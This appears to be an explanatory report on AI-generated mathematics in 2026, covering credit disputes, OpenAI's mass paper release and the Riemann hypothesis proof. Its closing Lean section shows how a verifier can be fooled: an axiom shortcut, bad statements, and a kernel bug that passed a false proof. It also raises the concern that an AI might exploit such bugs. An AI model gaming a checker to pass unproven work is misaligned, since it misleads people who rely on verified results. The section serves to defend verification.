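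The choice of a smooth force is weak evidence of a leak, because a smooth force is part of Fefferman's official problem and OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions of the problem. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas. Quanta Magazine says that both teams relied heavily on those ideas, yet the history of the problem in OpenAI's paper does not mention the two men.

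A second question is whether OpenAI's model learned from the pair's drafts, which they put into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI and got no answer, but he does not claim that it happened. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data for the proof. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, settling the question would require the release of the agents' logs, as well as knowing which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on data from them.

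The angriest part of the dispute concerned two calls on September 6. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper on its Navier–Stokes proof, and Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. The Next Web reports that Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from his own work with Buckmaster. Bubeck says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of it. The accounts are compatible if Buckmaster also meant authorship of the paper on OpenAI's proof.

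Buckmaster also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says he meant to ask why anyone would take such a risk over unfounded accusations. He apologized for the wording and says he took it back immediately.

OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a smooth force. In its first message to Alpöge, it offered them all the academic credit for the Navier–Stokes result and said its model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster disputes the claim about human input, and OpenAI's account of how its staff directed the agents partly supports him. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that three days after the announcement, 25 Fields medalists signed an open letter criticizing AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding.

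### How experts reacted to the Navier–Stokes proof

In August, The Decoder wrote that the Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve any of them, although Noam Brown of OpenAI thought more computing power might help. Weeks later, Quanta Magazine called the Navier–Stokes result the most important proof by an AI model so far, by a significant margin. Buckmaster compared the moment to the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

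The existence of a blowup was less surprising. Córdoba says nobody believed in one for Navier–Stokes ten years ago, but opinion had been shifting since 2013, when a computer simulation suggested a blowup in the Euler equations. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that experts now widely expected a blowup with a smooth force and that a proof looked feasible soon.

Opinions differed on how much the proof settled. Fefferman was thrilled that the problem was solved and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reported that most experts normally leave out the outside force, so some might say that OpenAI had used a loophole. The version without a force was still open in September, and it was unclear whether the proof could be extended to it. Tao, who had warned days earlier that an AI solution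 might hold back the field, wrote that solving such problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

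## The OpenAI release of 722 papers, October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by the internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Most of the results cost far less than that proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduces the public GitHub repository that holds the papers. OpenAI had tested the model on about 4,000 open problems, the largest such test of an AI system so far. By comparison, Google had run Aletheia on 700 problems, and FrontierMath Erdős has 68.

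### How the test worked

OpenAI sorted the 722 papers into 372 families, each with one or more papers on the same problem or closely related ones. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 103 families, with 188 papers, in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related areas. Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

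The problems vary widely in importance. Fortnow's list includes the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about what computers can approximate, and a result about how quickly a player can complete a snake-shaped figure in a game related to tic-tac-toe. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the problems.

The choice of problems affects the success rate much more than chance does. A rate of 9.3 percent on 4,000 problems has a standard error of only about half a percentage point, but a different list of 4,000 problems could have produced a very different rate.

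### The success rate

Leech and colleagues report that 63 percent of the 372 families are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. The table converts these shares into rates, counting each family as one problem.

| Outcome | Number | Share of problems posed |
|---|---|---|
| Problems posed | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Result families published | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 5.9% |
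| Special cases | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other results | about 37 | 0.9% |

Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3 percent with a rate of 45 percent that OpenAI had announced earlier. The lower rate is no evidence that the model had become worse, because the two rates would be comparable only if the problems had been equally hard and the model had spent as much effort on each. For example, a model that solves 60 percent of the problems within reach of known methods and 2 percent of the rest would solve 370 of 4,000 problems, or about 9 percent, if 500 were within reach. The same model would solve about 45 percent of a set of 100 problems if 75 were within reach.

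Famous problems do not seem to have been harder for the model. Leech and colleagues link 90 of its results to the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. Even if OpenAI gave it all 500, the model had some success with 18 percent, about twice its overall rate. The ranking is rough, but it suggests that the model also succeeded on problems that had received attention, whereas AI's successes with the Erdős problems in early 2026 were mostly on neglected ones.

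Only 78 of the 372 families, or 21 percent, are counterexamples. One of these concerns Borsuk's conjecture, which says that any bounded shape in n dimensions can be cut into n + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. In two dimensions, three pieces are always enough. The model proved that in nine dimensions ten pieces are sometimes too few. The other 294 families mostly prove or disprove a statement by a general argument, so the model did much more than search for constructions.

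### The cost of a result

OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, worth $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes agents had written about 130 billion tokens.

The average excludes failed attempts. If each unsolved problem cost as much as each solved one, OpenAI paid for almost 11 attempts per published result, which brings the cost per result to between about $1,000 and $11,000. All 4,000 problems would then have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, and the upper figure is comparable to the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

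OpenAI had disclosed less about a smaller release in August, when an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved ten problems in mathematics and computer science. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The October release did include the number of problems attempted. The cost of the August work was also unclear. Willison gives it as under $2,000 per problem, but *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI as putting the total cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000.

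### Zeros of the zeta function

The most celebrated paper in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to nearly all complex numbers s. The values of s at which the function equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Apart from well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that the real part of these other zeros is always 1/2.

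Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along the edges of this strip, and that region narrows farther up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros in the strip are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, and the two bounds together exclude zeros from a quarter of the strip.

As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80, and the prediction is off by at most about 10^70, or one part in 50 million. The full Riemann hypothesis implies a far smaller error, of about 10^40.

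The proof uses the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers, such as 12, that are divisible by a square greater than 1. For other numbers, it is +1 if they have an even number of prime factors and −1 if they have an odd number. Excluding zeros above 7/8 amounts to showing that the +1s and −1s up to x almost cancel, leaving a sum of at most roughly x^(7/8). Xie (2026) explains in *What the Machine Invented* that the model multiplied the terms of this sum by a family of weights based on sixth powers. It then converted the problem into one about a family based on squares, where mathematicians already knew that enough cancellation occurs on average.

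The paper is 199 pages long and also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. Its main theorem has a formal proof in Lean. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. OpenAI says the result did not come from the standard procedure, so it was not a typical three-hour result.

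### Equations in fractions

Another paper answers a version of a question that David Hilbert asked in 1900: is there an algorithm that can take any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and decide whether it has a solution? Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists for solutions in whole numbers, but the question was open for solutions in fractions. An equation can have a solution in fractions but not in whole numbers, as 2x = 1 does.

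The obvious approach was to find equations that are solvable in fractions exactly when a given number x is whole. Adding them to any other equation would force its solutions to be whole numbers, so an algorithm for fractions would also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody could find such equations. The model avoided the need for them by showing how to use an algorithm for fractions differently:

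1. Given an equation, start checking whole numbers one after another to see whether they solve it.
2. Between these checks, use the supposed algorithm to run a series of tests on related equations in fractions.
3. If a whole-number solution exists, the first search eventually finds it. If none exists, one of the tests eventually fails.

One of the two searches must therefore end, and it gives the answer for whole numbers. No algorithm can decide the question for whole numbers, so no algorithm for fractions exists. The difficult part is designing tests that are certain to fail when they should, and this takes up much of the 62-page paper. The paper had no Lean proof in October. It relies on two other new number theory results from the release, so a serious error in either would leave a gap in the proof.

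### The limits of approximation

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture comes with Lean code. In a unique game, every variable gets one of a fixed number of colors. Each constraint links two variables, and the color of one determines the color of the other. A program can easily check whether all the constraints can hold at once by trying each color for one variable and working out the colors that follow for the others.

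Subhash Khot conjectured that the task is very hard if a few constraints may fail. Unless P = NP, for any small margin there is a number of colors for which no efficient algorithm can distinguish games where nearly all constraints can hold together from games where hardly any can. The model proved this by translating a standard hard problem of logic into unique games.

Other papers in the same family prove some famous consequences directly. One concerns the problem of choosing as few points as possible in a network so that every link has a chosen endpoint. A simple method is to repeatedly take an uncovered link and choose both of its endpoints. The best solution must contain at least one of each such pair, so this method never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fixed factor smaller than two, again unless P = NP,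 so this method, which students learn early on, has essentially the best possible guarantee.

### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three papers on October 7, less than 24 hours after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. One of the three concerned a case of the Hodge conjecture. Another 14 papers needed revisions. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), these included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing one outdated citation.

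Three papers are 0.4 percent of the release, and all 17 are 2.4 percent. These percentages cover only the errors found within a few days, so they are not the overall error rate. Some of the papers run to 200 pages, and hardly anyone could have read more than a few by then. Fortnow notes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code.

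Estimates of how much of the release Lean has checked differ because they measure different things. Xena's figure of about 45 percent is the share of papers that came with any Lean code. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 percent on October 10. Xie looked only at 38 families about prominent problems, of which 19 had a formalized main result and another five had Lean code only for an accompanying result. OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs, so all these shares should rise.

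### What early readers found

The zeta function result impressed the first specialists to comment. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, wrote that for a human it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues quote another number theorist, Frank Calegari, as saying that "no one ever imagined" such a result without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. But the paper describes its contribution modestly, as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

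Xie's survey found that many of the papers apply known theorems to questions in other areas. A 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points helps settle a question about an infinite group, and a 2009 theorem about circuits helps with a question about prime factors. Xie also found new constructions and inequalities, but no new theory that could reorganize a field. The survey also lists cases in which the model rediscovered a known idea without citing its source. First Proof's referees had made similar complaints about other systems.

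The survey relied on AI to read each family and search the literature for earlier versions of its ideas. Its findings that an idea was not new are therefore more reliable than its findings that an idea was new. Anyone can check an earlier paper that contains the same idea, but the search may have missed an earlier version of an idea that seems new.

A better sign of originality is whether mathematicians can use the ideas elsewhere. Xie used a lemma from a paper about circuits with three layers of gates to prove that circuits with any fixed number of layers, three or more, need a very large number of gates to solve a certain problem. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function result, and researchers outside OpenAI began to build on it within days.

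### What the missing records could show

OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the rest, readers cannot tell whether the prompt contained a useful hint, such as a promising method or the fact that a conjecture was false. AlphaEvolve had done much better at searching for constructions when researchers gave it a hint.

The failures would be even more informative, because the 9.3 percent success rate doesn't show how the model failed on the other 3,630 or so problems, which led to no published result. It may have reported that it had no proof, in which case a mathematician could largely trust its answers. Or it may have written thousands of wrong proofs that OpenAI then had to filter out. Using it would then require a great deal of checking, as with Aletheia, whose graded solutions were mostly wrong.

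A full list of the 4,000 problems would also show which kinds the model could not solve. Outsiders cannot find this out because OpenAI has kept the model private, although an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI says it is working to release the model, which would let other researchers pose the same problems with their own prompts and count the wrong proofs.

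## The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, November 2026

On November 20, 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's partial result on the zeta function, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

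### What the zeros say about primes

As Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, explains, Euler discovered that the sum behind the zeta function, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. At s = 2, the factors for 2, 3 and 5 are 4/3, 9/8 and 25/24, and their product is about 1.56. Including more primes brings the product closer to the full sum, π²/6, which is about 1.645.

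Each zero of the function adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave's height grows roughly as x^β, where β is the zero's real part. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in the strip between 0 and 1 are on its center line. Since these zeros are symmetric about that line, this would make the waves as small as possible.

For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is too high by 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in estimating the number of primes below x is at most (√x log x)/(8π), except when x is small. When x is a million, this bound is about 550.

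The generalized Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions. One of these is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, with a plus sign for numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and a minus sign for those that leave remainder 3. Its zeros determine how evenly the primes split between the two groups. Below a million, 39,175 primes leave remainder 1 and 39,322 leave remainder 3. If the generalized hypothesis is true, such imbalances among the primes below x are at most roughly √x.

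Alpöge proved both hypotheses. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) notes that thousands of published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Maier adds that mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for wider families of functions, which the proof does not cover.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

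Anthropic had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis before. It reported in August that Claude had failed but had improved a related result as a by-product. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* says Claude raised a lower bound in a question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

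The successful attempt started from a different idea. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's note announcing the proof. Alpöge and Claude had worked together on many problems in the preceding months. The note's timeline for this problem begins on October 6, with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method, and ends on November 16 with the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

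Stepanov's method proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations modulo a prime p. For example, the number of solutions of y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo 101 is between 81 and 121, because it differs from p by at most 2√p. The method bounds the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them with high multiplicity. A polynomial has a zero of multiplicity 10 at x = 2 if (x − 2)¹⁰ divides it. Counted with multiplicity, a polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, so if a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero of multiplicity 10 at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

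One checks multiplicity by taking derivatives of the polynomial. A whole number is a constant, so its derivative is zero, and multiplicity has no obvious meaning for the ordinary primes.

Alpöge writes in his note that he had the two of them combine two very different ideas, one of them new, from a simplified problem. He also worked out which setting in the full problem resembled the simplified problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him. Its main suggestion was to replace multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, each of which imitates one unit of multiplicity. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with a different group of symmetries.

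Claude proposed that the chain should have about √X lifts for a sum over primes and their powers up to X. If X is a million, that is about a thousand successive lifts. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians and counted tens of comparable suggestions.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) says it is unclear how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power.

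### The route of the proof

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the Lean code and divides the argument into three parts:

1. Take a suitable combination of sums over primes and subtract its expected value. Show that what remains is at most about x^(1/2 + ε) for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), where ε can be as small as desired and Y as large as desired. If Y is 10,000, this range ends at a million.
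2. Show that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would push the sum above this ceiling somewhere in such a range. Therefore, no such zero exists.
3. Use the symmetry of the zeros to exclude those with real part less than 1/2.

The first part needs only an upper bound on the sum, because a zero to the right of the line would make the sum swing both up and down. The other two parts use well-understood methods, so nearly all the difficulty is in the first part, which uses the chains of theta lifts and several other large theories from modern number theory. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

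### Why there was no paper

Alpöge and Claude drafted a prose version, but according to Maier it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He expected others to simplify it greatly and planned to write it up properly.

He instead released 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines of code and no comments. They contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. The next day, volunteers certified the proof after checking it with several independent programs (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

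The short note that came with the code was of little help to specialists. One told Quanta Magazine that the Lean proof was the only reason to take it seriously.

The release came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which led to speculation about the timing. Alpöge rejected the cynical interpretation. According to the note quoted by Torres, the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which Alpöge had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

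### Attempts to explain it

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version of the Lean code on November 25. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof. The first draft, on November 21, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright, although it works through the simplest case in full.

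On December 2, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that needs a bound only on an average over fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). It does not derive the main arithmetic bound either. Both accounts explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from that bound, but readers still depend on Lean for the bound itself.

Hundreds of mathematicians nevertheless crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge on December 1 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

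### Masullo's draft

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo had written it without AI, and his former adviser, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned.

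About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the draft with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo's own account describes the draft as far from ready. Persiflage was skeptical of the draft but also of the AI reports, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to mistakes that are easy to fix.

Williams (2026) wrote on November 24 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians were still working through the draft. Its argument is completely different from Alpöge's, so it could contain useful ideas even if it has a serious gap.

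### Fluids without an outside force

Alpöge also announced two results about fluids that day. Tao (2026) lists them with the Riemann proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, from the result mathematicians then understood best to the one they understood least.

| Result | Who, with AI | What readers had on November 20 |
|---|---|---|
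| Blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force | Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | A human-readable proof and a Lean version |
| Blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | A rough paper with a broadly clear strategy, and a Lean version |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | A Lean version only |

The Navier–Stokes result is stronger than OpenAI's from September because it shows that a fluid can blow up in three dimensions with no outside force.

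Tao says the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected. The first step is to compute an approximate flow that is discretely self-similar, which means it keeps turning into a smaller, faster copy of itself. In the Navier–Stokes equations, a copy half the size moves twice as fast and takes a quarter of the time. If the first stage takes one second, the next takes 1/4 of a second, then 1/16, and so on. The stages add up to 4/3 seconds, and by then the speed has doubled infinitely many times.

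A computed flow satisfies the equations only approximately, so the second step is to prove that an exact solution exists close to it. In a much simpler case, 1.41² is less than 2 and 1.42² is more than 2, which proves that an exact square root of 2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42.

### The determinant and the permanent

VP ≠ VNP concerns the number of additions and multiplications that a calculation needs. The standard example compares two quantities computed from a square matrix. For the 2×2 matrix

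```
a  b
c  d
```

the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n×n matrix, both are sums of products that take one entry from each row and each column. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign, while the permanent adds them all. A 20×20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products.

The minus signs allow a shortcut. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so one can create zeros below the diagonal and then multiply the diagonal entries. For a 20×20 matrix, this takes a few thousand operations. The same subtraction changes the permanent. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has determinant 4 − 6 = −2 and permanent 4 + 6 = 10. Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives rows (1, 2) and (0, −2). The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has changed from 10 to −2.

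The permanent is useful for counting. Suppose a matrix has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. Each way of giving every worker a different job they can do adds 1 to the permanent, so the permanent is the number of such assignments.

VP is roughly the class of polynomials that can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications no greater than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The determinant belongs to VP. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent, and a fast method for the permanent would give fast methods for everything else in VNP. So VP ≠ VNP means that no fixed power of n is enough for the permanent. This holds for ordinary numbers but not modulo 2, where +1 and −1 are the same and the permanent equals the determinant.

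Anthropic released an AI-written proof on November 23, and OpenAI followed with another. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both come with Lean versions. In a post about the proofs, Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

### Quantum computers and random data

AI had settled another problem in theoretical computer science earlier that month. A quantum computer can sometimes solve a problem after reading exponentially fewer pieces of data than an ordinary computer, for example when the data repeats with a hidden period. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that such large savings require data with a special structure. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis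 conjecture with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem rules out exponential savings on most inputs for yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson reports that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

### P versus NP

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. P ≠ NP is the claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. For instance, it is easy to check a completed timetable for clashes, but finding one without clashes can be very hard. The new theorem does not settle P ≠ NP, because a general program can add and multiply but also compare numbers, inspect their digits and choose its next step based on the results.

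On December 3, Quanta Magazine described P versus NP as open. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, wrote in late November that he felt for the first time "that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Fortnow, another complexity theorist, also believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he stands by an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

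Bettors moved toward Aaronson's view. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 at over 50 percent, up from 5 percent a week earlier. He thinks the jump was an overreaction, but that 5 percent was too low.

### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

Some AI safety writers see the Riemann proof as evidence of danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Because people chose the problem beforehand, the proof is harder to dismiss than earlier successes, where skeptics could say that AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it.

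Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including developing better AI. He compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process might make it so.

Williams replies that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The same models might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

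The two views are partly compatible, because Yudkowsky's argument covers only tasks with a definite test, and a wedding has none. AI research is in between, because a program can measure whether a change makes a model train faster, but it is harder to test whether a research direction is worth pursuing. Alpöge's role also weakens the case for alarm somewhat, since he says he chose the direction that led to the proof.

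### Restricted results in cryptography

On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the companies had restricted access to weaknesses their AI had found in cryptography, and that these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked the companies to pause such research, but the statement announced no pause.

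## What a Lean check shows and what it leaves open

Volunteers certified the Riemann proof within a day, and nobody could have read its 17 million lines in that time. They relied instead on a few checks, most of which programs can carry out. Eight days before the proof's release, Kevin Buzzard had described these checks on Xena as four questions to ask about Lean code written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?
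2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel, the program that gives the verdict?

### From a statement to a proof

Buzzard's example of a wrong statement, slightly adapted, is the following:

```
def FermatWrong : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This definition looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's ℕ includes 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition because it checks only whether the statement is well-formed, not whether it is true. Adding the conditions 0 < a and 0 < b would correct the statement.

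Nobody could prove this version, so people would probably notice the mistake. As with benchmark problems, a mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a proof of it.

Once the statement is right, someone has to compile the code. Buzzard does this in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files. He reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

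Code can also compile without proving anything. Lean accepts these two lines:

```
axiom shortcut : FermatWrong
theorem fermat : FermatWrong := shortcut
```

An axiom needs no proof, so this "theorem" only repeats a false assumption. Such a line would be easy to miss among millions of others. Malicious code could also change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement.

Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator to prevent this. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as plain data, which the kernel checks outside the sandbox. According to comparator's page in Lean's package index, a theorem that passes matches the one in the trusted file and uses only approved axioms. Lean's reference manual recommends the tool for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. But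 a bug in the kernel could still cause comparator to accept an invalid proof.

### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, written with the help of AI, that was wrong even though it passed the kernel's check.

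Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which any other statement can be proved. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and then released corrected versions of Lean.

The bug concerned nested definitions, in which a new type of data appears inside another type. For example, a tree can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. If the definition had a parameter that none of the data used, the parameter disappeared in the conversion and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and use it to derive `False`.

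The part of Lean that reads ordinary code would have rejected the expression, so exploiting the bug required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. According to Lean's release notes, Comparator alone did not protect against it.

### Whether a second checker helps

Users can also check an exported proof with a separately written program, such as nanoda. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz "disproof". It examined the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept that expression. Nanoda's developer had fixed this bug a week before Gopinathan reported the one in the kernel, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

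Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second checkers are not worthwhile. He wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared them to a spare car, towed on a trailer, that breaks down when the first car does.

De Moura's postmortem, two days later, contained some evidence against this view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. But Lean's release notes describe a later kernel bug that led to a false proof, and nanoda accepted that proof too.

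A second checker helps only if it fails in different places from the first. Lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the kernel in July because it handled these definitions with logic copied from the kernel. Nanoda did not have that bug, so getting an invalid proof past both it and the kernel took two separate mistakes.

The bugs raised the concern that an AI might exploit one when it could not find a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen any AI agent try this without explicit instructions.

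### Checkers with proofs of their own

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, thought the real solution was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working on one, lean4lean, for years, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work exposed one kernel bug. But the proof was not finished when the bugs of 2026 appeared.

Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote another checker, con-leche, and a proof of its reliability. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all the definitions and theorems can be interpreted as statements about sets in a way that makes the theorems true. Since no interpretation makes `False` true, con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

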